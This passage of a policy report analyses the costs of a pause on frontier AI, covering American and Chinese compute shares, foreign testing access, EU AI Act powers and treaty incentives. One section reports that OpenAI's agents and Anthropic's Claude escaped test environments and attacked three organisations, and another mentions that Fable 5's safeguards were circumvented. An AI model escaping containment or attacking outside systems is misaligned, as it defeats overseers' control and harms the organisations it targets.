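Twelve developers trained these 33 models. Seven are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei), and the other two are Mistral AI of France and Aramco of Saudi Arabia. The American companies make up 58 per cent of the developers but trained 79 per cent of the models (26 of 33).

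Only two models on the list are estimated to exceed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and both are from American companies: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

A pause with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP would apply to far more developers. A training run of that size can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). Epoch AI's page also names models between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP from Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Chinese company 01.AI. Adding these three developers lowers the American share to 7 of 15, or 47 per cent. A complete list would probably include dozens of developers, with more from the United States and others from many additional countries. The AI Index's figure of 56 per cent for notable models also suggests an American share of around half.

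| Threshold in FLOP | Developers stopped | American share of developers |
|---|---|---|
| **10²³** | At least 15: 7 American, 6 Chinese, 1 French, 1 Saudi | About half |
| **10²⁵** | 12: 7 American, 3 Chinese, 1 French, 1 Saudi | 58 per cent |
| **10²⁶** | 2, both American | 100 per cent |

The threshold has much less effect on the American share of lost revenue. Lowering it from 10²⁵ to 10²³ would add many developers, but most of them earn little compared with OpenAI or Anthropic, so the American share would stay high. Raising it to 10²⁶ could put the whole direct loss on American companies and leave Chinese companies free to train up to that limit.

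These counts are already out of date, and a pause at 10²⁶ would now stop more than two companies. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that about 30 notable models would be above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Some may well be Chinese. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold will cover more foreign developers, and the American share will fall.

The estimates can also put a model on the wrong side of a compute threshold. Many developers do not disclose how much computation they used, so Epoch AI sometimes infers it from a model's test scores. For models with known figures, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10²⁴. Claude Opus 4 may have taken as little as 5 × 10²⁵, in which case xAI would be the only developer on the list above 10²⁶. A treaty that relied on such estimates could stop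 the wrong company, which is a good reason to require developers to report their training runs.

### How far behind Chinese and open models are

The cost of a pause also depends on how quickly a rival that kept working could catch up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. The institute gave each open model the same tests as earlier closed ones, found the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases.

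The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The higher one comes from long attacks on simulated networks. In one 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations than short tasks, and because a model with enough hacking skill may still fail at a long attack if it loses track of its plan.

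Other estimates are similar or slightly longer. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives a gap of six to seven months, also in hacking, for Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the general American lead at six to nine months. An earlier report by the UK AI Security Institute cited outside data showing that open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months in general performance.

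Test scores can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the AI Index, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. But a small difference in score may represent several months of work if the remaining questions are very hard.

None of these figures measures the whole American lead. AISI compared open models with closed ones, but some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. AISI also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the gap. But comparing release dates can't show how far ahead American companies' unreleased models are. AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April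 2026.

### What a one-sided pause would do to the lead

Suppose a pause stopped American companies from developing better models but did not bind Chinese ones. The American lead at the end would be

lead afterwards = L − r × P

where L is the lead at the start in months, P is the length of the pause in months, and r is the progress that Chinese developers make in each month of the pause, measured in months of normal American progress. If r is 1, they advance as fast as American companies normally do.

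| Length of pause | American lead if r = 1 | American lead if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **3 months** | 1 to 4 months | 2.5 to 5.5 months |
| **6 months** | From 2 months behind to 1 month ahead | 1 to 4 months |
| **12 months** | 5 to 8 months behind | From 2 months behind to 1 month ahead |

The table uses AISI's range of four to seven months for L. It assumes that hacking ability is a fair guide to AI in general, that the pause also stops American research, and that nobody steals or copies unreleased American models.

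The right value of r is uncertain. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half in about a year, which would put r at around 1.2. But Chinese companies may advance more slowly with nobody to follow. One way to catch up is distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and a pause would leave them with no newer American models to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far distillation and talent can make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined.

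The American advantage in chips would survive a pause and could help American companies recover. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than the lead of a few months. Wang estimates about seven times as much. Parrack calculates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast from the same starting point.

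At that speed, the American company would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month. It would need about nine months to catch up after a 12-month pause that left it eight months behind, and just over two months after a six-month pause that left it two months behind.

China could not easily remove America's advantage in computing power during a pause by making its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. But China might smuggle in more chips or pool those it has in a single project, and the United States might loosen its export controls.

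Parrack's own conclusion is about a slowdown, not a complete stop. American companies would spend less of their computing power on research while still selling their existing models. They could afford this much more easily than the pause in the table, and Parrack thinks it might save time by avoiding setbacks. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

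Ordinary safety rules would have an even smaller effect on the American lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, estimated that the concrete rules under discussion would change the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. The post adds that most people who want a full pause want China to stop too. In that case, r would be zero and the lead would not change.

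### Costs outside the United States

Besides the developers' losses, a pause would impose costs on chip suppliers outside the United States. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. TSMC depends on extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and which only the Dutch company ASML can make, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. South Korea supplies much of the specialised memory. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an unsigned online guide, also lists Japanese makers of silicon wafers and of the light-sensitive chemicals used to pattern them.

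A pause of a few weeks would probably do chip suppliers little harm, because customers order chips well in advance and could use them to run existing models. A pause of a year or more might lead developers to cancel new data centres, which would hurt Taiwan and South Korea more than the United States because chips make up more of their exports. Their governments could therefore oppose a long pause for the same reason as the US government, even though neither has a leading frontier developer.

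The cost of pausing Google DeepMind's work is hard to assign to one country, because Google is American but many of DeepMind's staff work in London. During a short pause, Google could keep paying them and move them to safety research or existing products. If the pause lasted, Britain could lose skilled jobs and some of the tax they bring in, though Google's shareholders would still bear most of the lost profit.

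A count of data centres overstates what host countries have at stake, because most of the centres also do work unrelated to frontier AI. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, and Stanford HAI also notes relatively high numbers in Canada, Australia and Brazil. The countries with the most to lose are probably those still waiting for large AI projects, since an investor can cancel a planned data centre more easily than abandon a finished one. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists Australia, Malaysia and Japan among the countries where companies plan sites of several hundred megawatts. It projects that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, Europe 5 per cent and other countries apart from the United States 11 per cent, which leaves the United States about 69 per cent.

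Users would lose too, and revenue figures hardly show it. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in 2025, of whom only around 5 per cent paid, according to 张. The United States has roughly 340 million people, so even if every one of them used ChatGPT, more than 60 per cent of its users would live elsewhere. A pause would delay better models, though users would keep the ones they already have. For example, a hospital in Kenya that would have used a better model to read scans would have to wait for it.

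Some American companies might gain from a pause that bound only American developers. Customers who wanted the newest models would turn to Chinese ones, and American companies would earn part of what those customers spent. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting its Kimi K3 model, which would leave them at least 70 per cent.

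Nobody has a reliable figure for all of these losses together, but a simple calculation shows how they change the American share. Suppose the United States bears 90 per cent of the cost to developers and their owners and 40 per cent of the cost to suppliers and users. If the two groups split the total cost equally, the American share is 65 per cent. If developers and their owners bear three-quarters of the total, it is about 78 per cent. The 40 per cent and the split between the groups are guesses, but the American share is almost certainly lower than the 90 per cent that the developers' revenue implies.

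### Whether concentration makes a pause easier

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion, because if most frontier AI development is in one country, that country's government could stop most of it under its own laws, without waiting for a treaty. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government could order them to refuse large training runs, which would also affect foreign developers who rent their machines. A pause would be far harder to organise among twenty countries with equal shares.

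This is a good argument about what the US government could do, but a much weaker prediction of what it will do, because the United States could impose a pause more easily than any other country and would also lose the most from it. Trump rejects outside control, which only his government could put in place quickly.

The concentration of leading AI developers in the United States also makes a pause easy to start, but not easy to maintain. Once Chinese developers caught up, they might have the most capable model, and an American order would no longer stop development at the frontier. The US government could slow them by enforcing its export controls better, but it could not restrict models whose weights are already public.

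The concentration of leading AI companies in the United States may therefore be most useful for a short emergency stop. If a test revealed an urgent danger, Washington could halt these companies for a month or two with little risk to their lead, and use the time to fix the problem or seek Chinese cooperation. For a longer pause, it would need China to stop as well.

The opportunity for a pause may also shrink. The American share of new computing power is still rising, which makes a pause imposed by Washington more feasible. But Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, which suggests that more developers, in more countries, will reach today's level. A government trying to stop dangerous models at that level would then have to deal with many more of them.

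### Cost and net effect

The United States could bear most of the cost of a pause and still be better off. It would gain if the harm that the pause prevented in the United States were greater than the country's share of the cost.

In the earlier invented example, a pause costs the world $100 billion and a disaster would do $2.5 trillion of harm in the United States. If the American share of the cost is 65 per cent, the country pays $65 billion and gains from the pause when the chance of disaster is above 2.6 per cent. With the original 80 per cent share, the threshold was 3.2 per cent.

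That calculation assumes the pause removes the danger completely. More often, a pause would delay a risky model while people worked on making it safer. If their work halved the chance of disaster, the United States would gain only if the original chance was above 5.2 per cent. If they learned nothing, the country would have paid $65 billion mainly to postpone the disaster. The work companies and institutes do during a pause can therefore matter as much as how the cost is divided.

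Some of the cost is also only a delay. A customer who would have bought a better model in March may buy it in September instead, so the developer loses six months of sales but keeps the customer. But a patient who would have benefited from a new drug in March may not live until September. Interest on a data centre loan also keeps accruing during the pause.

Parrack argues that a slower pace would give American companies time to protect their models and methods from foreign spies, and that without such protection China could take much of the American lead overnight. This part of the benefit would go mainly to the United States, because American companies own most of the secrets worth stealing.

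## Whether foreign institutes can test or stop American models without US consent

A foreign institute can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees, and in 2026 the US government showed that it can get a developer to refuse. A foreign government can keep a finished model off its own market without US consent, but it cannot stop a company from developing that model in the United States.

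### US limits on foreign access before September 2026

Anthropic decided for itself who could use the first of its Mythos models, which it finished in April 2026. Because the model was unusually good at hacking, the company gave it to selected organisations to look for weaknesses in their own software, under Project Glasswing. AISI also tested the model. It was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

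According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. Officials believed that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which AISI had helped to test in the weeks before the model's launch. The order's wording also covered AISI staff who were not US nationals.

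The government's legal basis was new and doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted remote use of the model as an export, although it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. The department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said that other agencies had not reviewed the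 order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Allies got no special treatment. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report in which a source close to Trump gave Britain "zero chance" of an exemption. The EU negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, then lost it within days of Anthropic's offer, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that G7 leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme for allied countries or companies at their summit that month. The White House promised only "an open line of communication with our allies", in a statement quoted in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

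On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a group of trusted organisations, all of them American. Four days later it lifted the restrictions on both models.

The government got OpenAI to limit a release without issuing an order. In late June, before it lifted the restrictions on Anthropic, it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and OpenAI did so, although Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Two unnamed people told CNBC that by July both companies needed government approval for the lists of partners who could use their restricted models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, but the White House maintained that participation was voluntary. In August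 officials met the companies to settle a security review of closed models before release, but TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) found it unclear how the government would enforce the review.

### The dispute over British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received the model before its release, although comparable American organisations had. According to the newspaper, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no reason. British officials told the newspaper that they feared a wider turn to protectionism among American developers.

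OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that same week, on 3 September. The Cabinet Office cited this test in a statement to ITPro for *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* and did not criticise Anthropic. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing a Mythos model in September after months of talks, but it got the older Mythos 5.

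On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of making sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. A senior official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

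The official's claim about a standing policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier tests. AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June and Astra before its launch in September. American officials may have tested first both times, in which case the policy only set the order of testing. If they did not, the policy was newer than the official implied.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed course and would again let developers give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, described this as a softer stance on international safety work. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK" but expected a fight over Britain's plan to call for international regulation.

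The evidence for these events varies a good deal:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **12 June** | Order cutting off foreign nationals | Anthropic's statement; a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter |
| **Mid-June** | Refusal of a British exemption | One unnamed source, in the Telegraph |
| **1 September** | Release of Mythos 5.1 without British testing | Financial Times report; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
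| **24 September** | Report of the White House request | Two unnamed sources in Politico; an unnamed British official |
| **11 October** | Report of the reversal | The Telegraph; the companies and Trump's representatives did not immediately comment |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports the official's confirmation of the June letter, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports what Politico's sources said. Nobody has confirmed that the White House was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic wrote at the time that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI lost access for 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. If the request was already in force when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1,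 AISI lost access for at least 40 days.

### Access dependence

AISI depends on both Anthropic and the US government for access to Anthropic's models. It has no legal power to make Anthropic hand over a model, and no way to challenge a White House request to the company. In June there was at least a written order that a customer could challenge in court, but in September there seems to have been only a request, which left nothing to appeal.

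Companies have good reasons to agree to such requests. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Anthropic had learned this in June, and the Pentagon had already designated it a supply-chain risk, so it had little to gain from a quarrel with Washington over a British test.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expects the problem to get worse, and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The administration's decision in October to restore access within weeks of closing it counts somewhat against his view, though it could close access again. The United States also loses something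 by shutting AISI out because, as the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out, the British institute has more overall capacity than the US centre.

Foreign institutes can do some testing without anyone's permission. Once a model is on general sale, an institute can buy the same access as any other customer, although the company can close the account and the usual refusals and filters stay on. With an open model, testers can download the weights and test them however they like. AISI can therefore examine Z.ai's GLM-5.2 more thoroughly than a closed American model whose developer refuses to cooperate. Neither route works for a closed model still in development, the stage at which a pause would be most useful.

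Giving foreign institutes the power to pause development could make it harder for them to get access to American models. At present, an unwelcome finding by AISI embarrasses a developer somewhat and perhaps leads it to make a few fixes. If the same finding could stop a training run, the developer and the US government would have much more reason to keep the testers out. Any treaty that gives foreign institutes a say in calling a pause therefore has to guarantee their access and specify what happens if a government withholds it. One possible rule is to treat a refusal as a failed test.

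### The EU's powers under the AI Act

The EU relies less on voluntary cooperation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code, through programming interfaces or other technical means. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall the model.

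A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the revenue rates Rhodium Group estimated for 2026, 3 per cent would be almost $2 billion for Anthropic and $1.2 billion for OpenAI. The actual ceilings would be lower because the Act uses the previous year's turnover and both companies have grown fast. Even $2 billion is about 0.14 per cent of Anthropic's estimated market value, so the threat of losing the European market probably matters more than the fine.

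RUSI contrasts the Commission's powers, which have a published legal basis, with the American early-access arrangement, in which a classified threshold determines which models the government sees first. A developer can read the AI Act and argue about it in court, but it has much less basis for challenging criteria that nobody outside the government can see.

The Commission's regulatory powers also make developers reluctant to give its AI Office more access than they must, because the office could use what it learns against them. AISI cannot fine anyone, which probably helps explain why companies have let it see models so early. Under the Act's code of practice, outside evaluators should receive "appropriate access", but the code does not define the term.

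The first test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents and by Anthropic's Claude, which attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. In October the Commission asked both companies for more details, including whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it requested information and is assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

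### Whether the Act covers research

It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach.

The companies' best argument is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a model goes on the market. Both companies were running tests when the break-ins happened. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is not obviously such a trial.

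The Commission can cite Article 55 in response, which obliges developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the poor assessment broke the law, and the break-ins are evidence that the assessment was poor.

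Whether a company can invoke the exclusion for work before a model reaches the market may depend largely on which model it was testing. The exclusion is hard to invoke for a model the company already sold in the EU, but the company has a much better case if the model was an unreleased prototype. Even then, the Commission could ask whether the company's safety procedures for the models it does sell were adequate, though that is a less direct way of dealing with an attack.

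Whether the European Commission has authority over a model before its developer brings it to Europe matters for a pause, because training is part of development. The companies say it does not. If the Commission is right that it does, it could punish a developer for careless training in California, though it could not send anyone to switch off the computers. That power would be as close as any foreign body has come to regulating frontier development in the United States.

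### Barring a model and stopping its development

Testing a model, barring it from a market and stopping its development require the consent of different people:

| Act by a foreign government | Whose consent it needs | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing a closed model before release** | The developer's and, in practice, Washington's | AISI's tests since 2024 |
| **Barring a model from its own market** | Nobody's | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 |
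| **Stopping development in the United States** | The US government's | None |

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023 over its handling of personal data, and did not need US permission to do so. OpenAI blocked Italian users, changed its privacy notices and controls, and restored the service about four weeks later. It continued to work on its models throughout.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the same difference on a much larger scale. The aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded it on 11 March. That day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told other regulators that the aircraft was airworthy. Britain and the EU grounded it on 12 March. By the time the FAA did the same on 13 March, foreign regulators had already barred the aircraft from much of the world's airspace.

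None of them had the power to order Boeing to stop building the aircraft. Boeing kept building it at a reduced rate and parked about 400 undelivered aircraft. It suspended production in January 2020, ten months after the groundings, because it could not deliver what it built. A bar on sales can therefore eventually stop production. But the FAA had also grounded the aircraft, so Boeing had lost its home market too, and foreign groundings alone might not have stopped production.

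An AI developer would hold out longer than Boeing did, because a parked airliner earns nothing, while a model barred from outside use can still write the company's code and help build its successor. The developer would also keep its American customers. Chatham House similarly points out that the US government's own restrictions apply just before release and do nothing to slow development at the frontier.

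Barring a model from the European market also doesn't protect Europeans from every danger it poses. Grounding an aircraft over Europe protects people there from that aircraft, but barring a model protects them from misuse by its European customers, not from a pathogen designed with its help elsewhere or an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California. For the risks that lead people to propose a pause, a market bar is mainly a way to put pressure on the developer.

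### A legal duty to give access

Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit frontier models to AISI before release. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants mandatory testing because an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". Andy Burnham has offered new laws if the public needs protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have offices in Britain, and such a law could apply to them.

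The law would work well against a company that was merely reluctant, but badly against one whose own government had told it to refuse. Anthropic could not obey both a British law requiring it to share a model and an American order forbidding it to. It would almost certainly obey the American order, since most of its staff, computers and customers are in the United States. It might then delay or cancel its British launch.

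The United States would probably respond by extending its export controls to foreign testing. It has already claimed that remote access to a model is an export, so it could require a licence before a developer showed an unreleased model to AISI. The courts may reject that claim, but the bill before Congress would remove the doubt. Trump's February 2025 order on foreign rules that harm American companies also gives him a justification for tariffs.

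An agreement between governments would avoid this conflict. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that countries negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. In September the White House said the purpose of its request was to secure American systems before others saw the models. Britain could accept that and propose that the US government test a model first. AISI would then receive it after, say, ten days and at least three weeks before release, which would leave enough time for useful work.

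Washington might accept such terms from Britain, its closest ally, more readily than from the Network as a whole. The administration could still ignore the agreement if it wished, but a quiet telephone call to two companies would then break a promise to an ally, which is harder to do casually.

### Conditions on market entry

A government could bar a frontier model from its market until an approved institute had tested it. This is easier to defend than requiring developers to give early access to every model, because each country already decides which medicines, cars and aircraft it admits. A developer that objected could choose not to sell there.

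The force of a condition on market access depends on the size of the market and of the demand. If a developer earns 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU, a test that delays its launch there by 30 days would cost it at most 1.6 per cent of a year's revenue (20 per cent × 30 ÷ 365), whereas leaving the EU market would cost it 20 per cent every year. It would almost certainly accept the test. But if the EU demanded that it stop training its next model everywhere for a year, the company could lose its place among the leading developers and much of the growth its investors expect. Many companies would leave the EU market instead. Conditions on market access can therefore secure tests and better safeguards, and perhaps a delay, but probably not a pause in development.

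Britain would have less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller. Neither would have any leverage over a model that its developer did not plan to sell in their markets. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations when AISI first asked for it, so a rule about the British market would not have applied. Such a rule would also not apply to models that companies use only for their own research, which may be the most dangerous.

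Delaying a model's release in Europe would also harm European users. A hospital or a bank would have to wait for a better model while its American competitors used it, though some users would get around the restriction. If the model was good at finding software flaws, the delay could leave European networks more exposed to attack, and a government would have to weigh that risk against the benefits of the test.

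The Trump administration would probably treat the condition as a trade barrier and threaten tariffs, as it has over other European technology rules. But it would also have reasons to settle, because it wants other countries to adopt American AI. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the June order damaged that aim by making other countries more frustrated with American technology and more eager to be independent of it. A long dispute over market entry would do the same. American companies would also press for a compromise, since they would be losing sales to Chinese developers whose open models had passed the test.

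That last point holds only if the rule treats developers from all countries alike. If the EU tested American models strictly and let Chinese ones in without a test, the American complaint of discrimination would be justified.

### Recognition of one another's results

National institutes could also agree to accept one another's tests. The US centre would test an American model and share its findings with the others, and AISI would do the same for a British one. A developer would face one thorough test instead of ten, and its unreleased models would not have to leave the country.

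Aviation has long worked this way. Under agreements between governments, regulators largely accept the safety certificates issued by the manufacturer's home regulator and check only some points themselves. The 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this system, because the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work and foreign regulators had relied on the result. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020. The EU's regulator did its own review, including test flights, and cleared it two months later. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023, a delay that many people attributed partly to bad relations between China and the United States.

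Other governments would also have to take the US centre's results on trust, with less reason to do so. The centre has little money, and one of its official tasks is to resist foreign regulation. If it reported that a model was safe, they could not tell whether it had tested the model thoroughly enough or whether the White House had softened the conclusion.

Recognition also removes a second check. Suppose each of two institutes misses one dangerous model in five. If both test every model and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one dangerous model in 25. If one accepts the other's result, they will miss one in five. In practice the gain would be smaller, since institutes use similar methods and often the same software. Two tests also produce more false alarms. But OpenAI and AISI got different results for Astra, which shows that a second team can find what the first one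 missed.

A workable agreement would let each institute accept the others' results by default and repeat part of a test when it had doubts. The testing institute would share its methods, the amount of computing power it used and its records of what the model did, and would host a few foreign staff during the tests. Britain and the United States did much of this in their joint tests of 2024. AISI's free testing software, *Inspect*, would make it easier to rerun the same tasks.

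The United States would probably prefer recognition to the other remedies as long as other countries were accepting American results, because it would keep control of access and its companies would face fewer demands. It would be much less willing to accept a foreign institute's finding that an American model was dangerous, at least if the finding obliged it to act. A first agreement might therefore require the host country only to answer such a finding in writing within a fixed time. The US government would still decide whether to stop a model, but it would have to explain why it let one continue.

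## Whether other countries would join, with or without the United States

Most countries would lose little by joining a pause that included both the United States and China, because they have little frontier development to stop. Without the United States, they would gain almost nothing by joining, since American companies would carry on. A pause therefore depends mainly on whether anyone can make it worthwhile for the United States, which has the most to lose. Environmental treaties have faced the same problem for decades; the United States pushed hard for the Montreal Protocol on ozone but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

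### Why states join costly treaties

There is no world government to force a country to sign a treaty or keep its promises, so a treaty lasts only if each member would rather stay in than leave. Economists call a treaty that meets this condition self-enforcing. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) examined two mathematical models of these treaties and found that the treaties achieve little when many countries share the problem.

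The main reason a country might not join a treaty is free-riding. A country that stays out of a climate treaty enjoys the same climate as the countries that pay to protect it. When a treaty has many members, one more makes little difference to the result, so each government is tempted to leave the work to the others. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though depending on the problem, that limit can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

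Governments have several ways to discourage free-riding. A minimum participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it, so no country has to bear the burden alone. Members can also pay countries that would lose by joining, or restrict trade with countries that stay out.

These remedies can backfire. A treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require a real change in their behaviour, and Barrett (2008) warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that improving one of these often weakens another. If negotiators add penalties, for example, governments ask for easier targets to avoid being penalised. A pause could fail in the same way, because many governments would happily sign one whose compute threshold was too high to affect any of their companies.

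### An invented example

Suppose ten countries are considering a pause. The United States would lose 70 by pausing, China 20 and each of the other eight 1.25, for a total of 100. The real American share of the losses appears to be close to this, at about two-thirds. Each country would gain 30 from the prevented harm, but only if both the United States and China paused.

| | Cost | Gain | Net result | Net result if each of the eight pays the US 5.50 |
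|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 70 | 30 | −40 | +4 |
| **China** | 20 | 30 | +10 | +10 |
| **Each of the other eight** | 1.25 | 30 | +28.75 | +23.25 |
| **All ten together** | 100 | 300 | +200 | +200 |

The pause is worth 200 to the ten countries together, but the United States loses 40. An American government that considered only the country's own gains and losses would refuse to join, even if it accepted every figure in the table.

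If the United States did refuse, the gain would disappear for everyone. China would lose 20 by going ahead and each of the others would lose 1.25, so none of them would have a reason to do it.

The eight could solve this by paying the United States. Its loss of 40 comes to 5 for each of them, so slightly more than 5 from each would make the pause worthwhile for it. The eight don't have to gain as much as the United States. Each could cover its share as long as it gained more than 6.25, which is the 5 plus the cost of its own pause.

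*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 paper, argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. In the table's example, self-interest would lead the United States to join without payment only if China paused too and the American government valued the avoided harm at more than 70, which is more than twice the table's figure.

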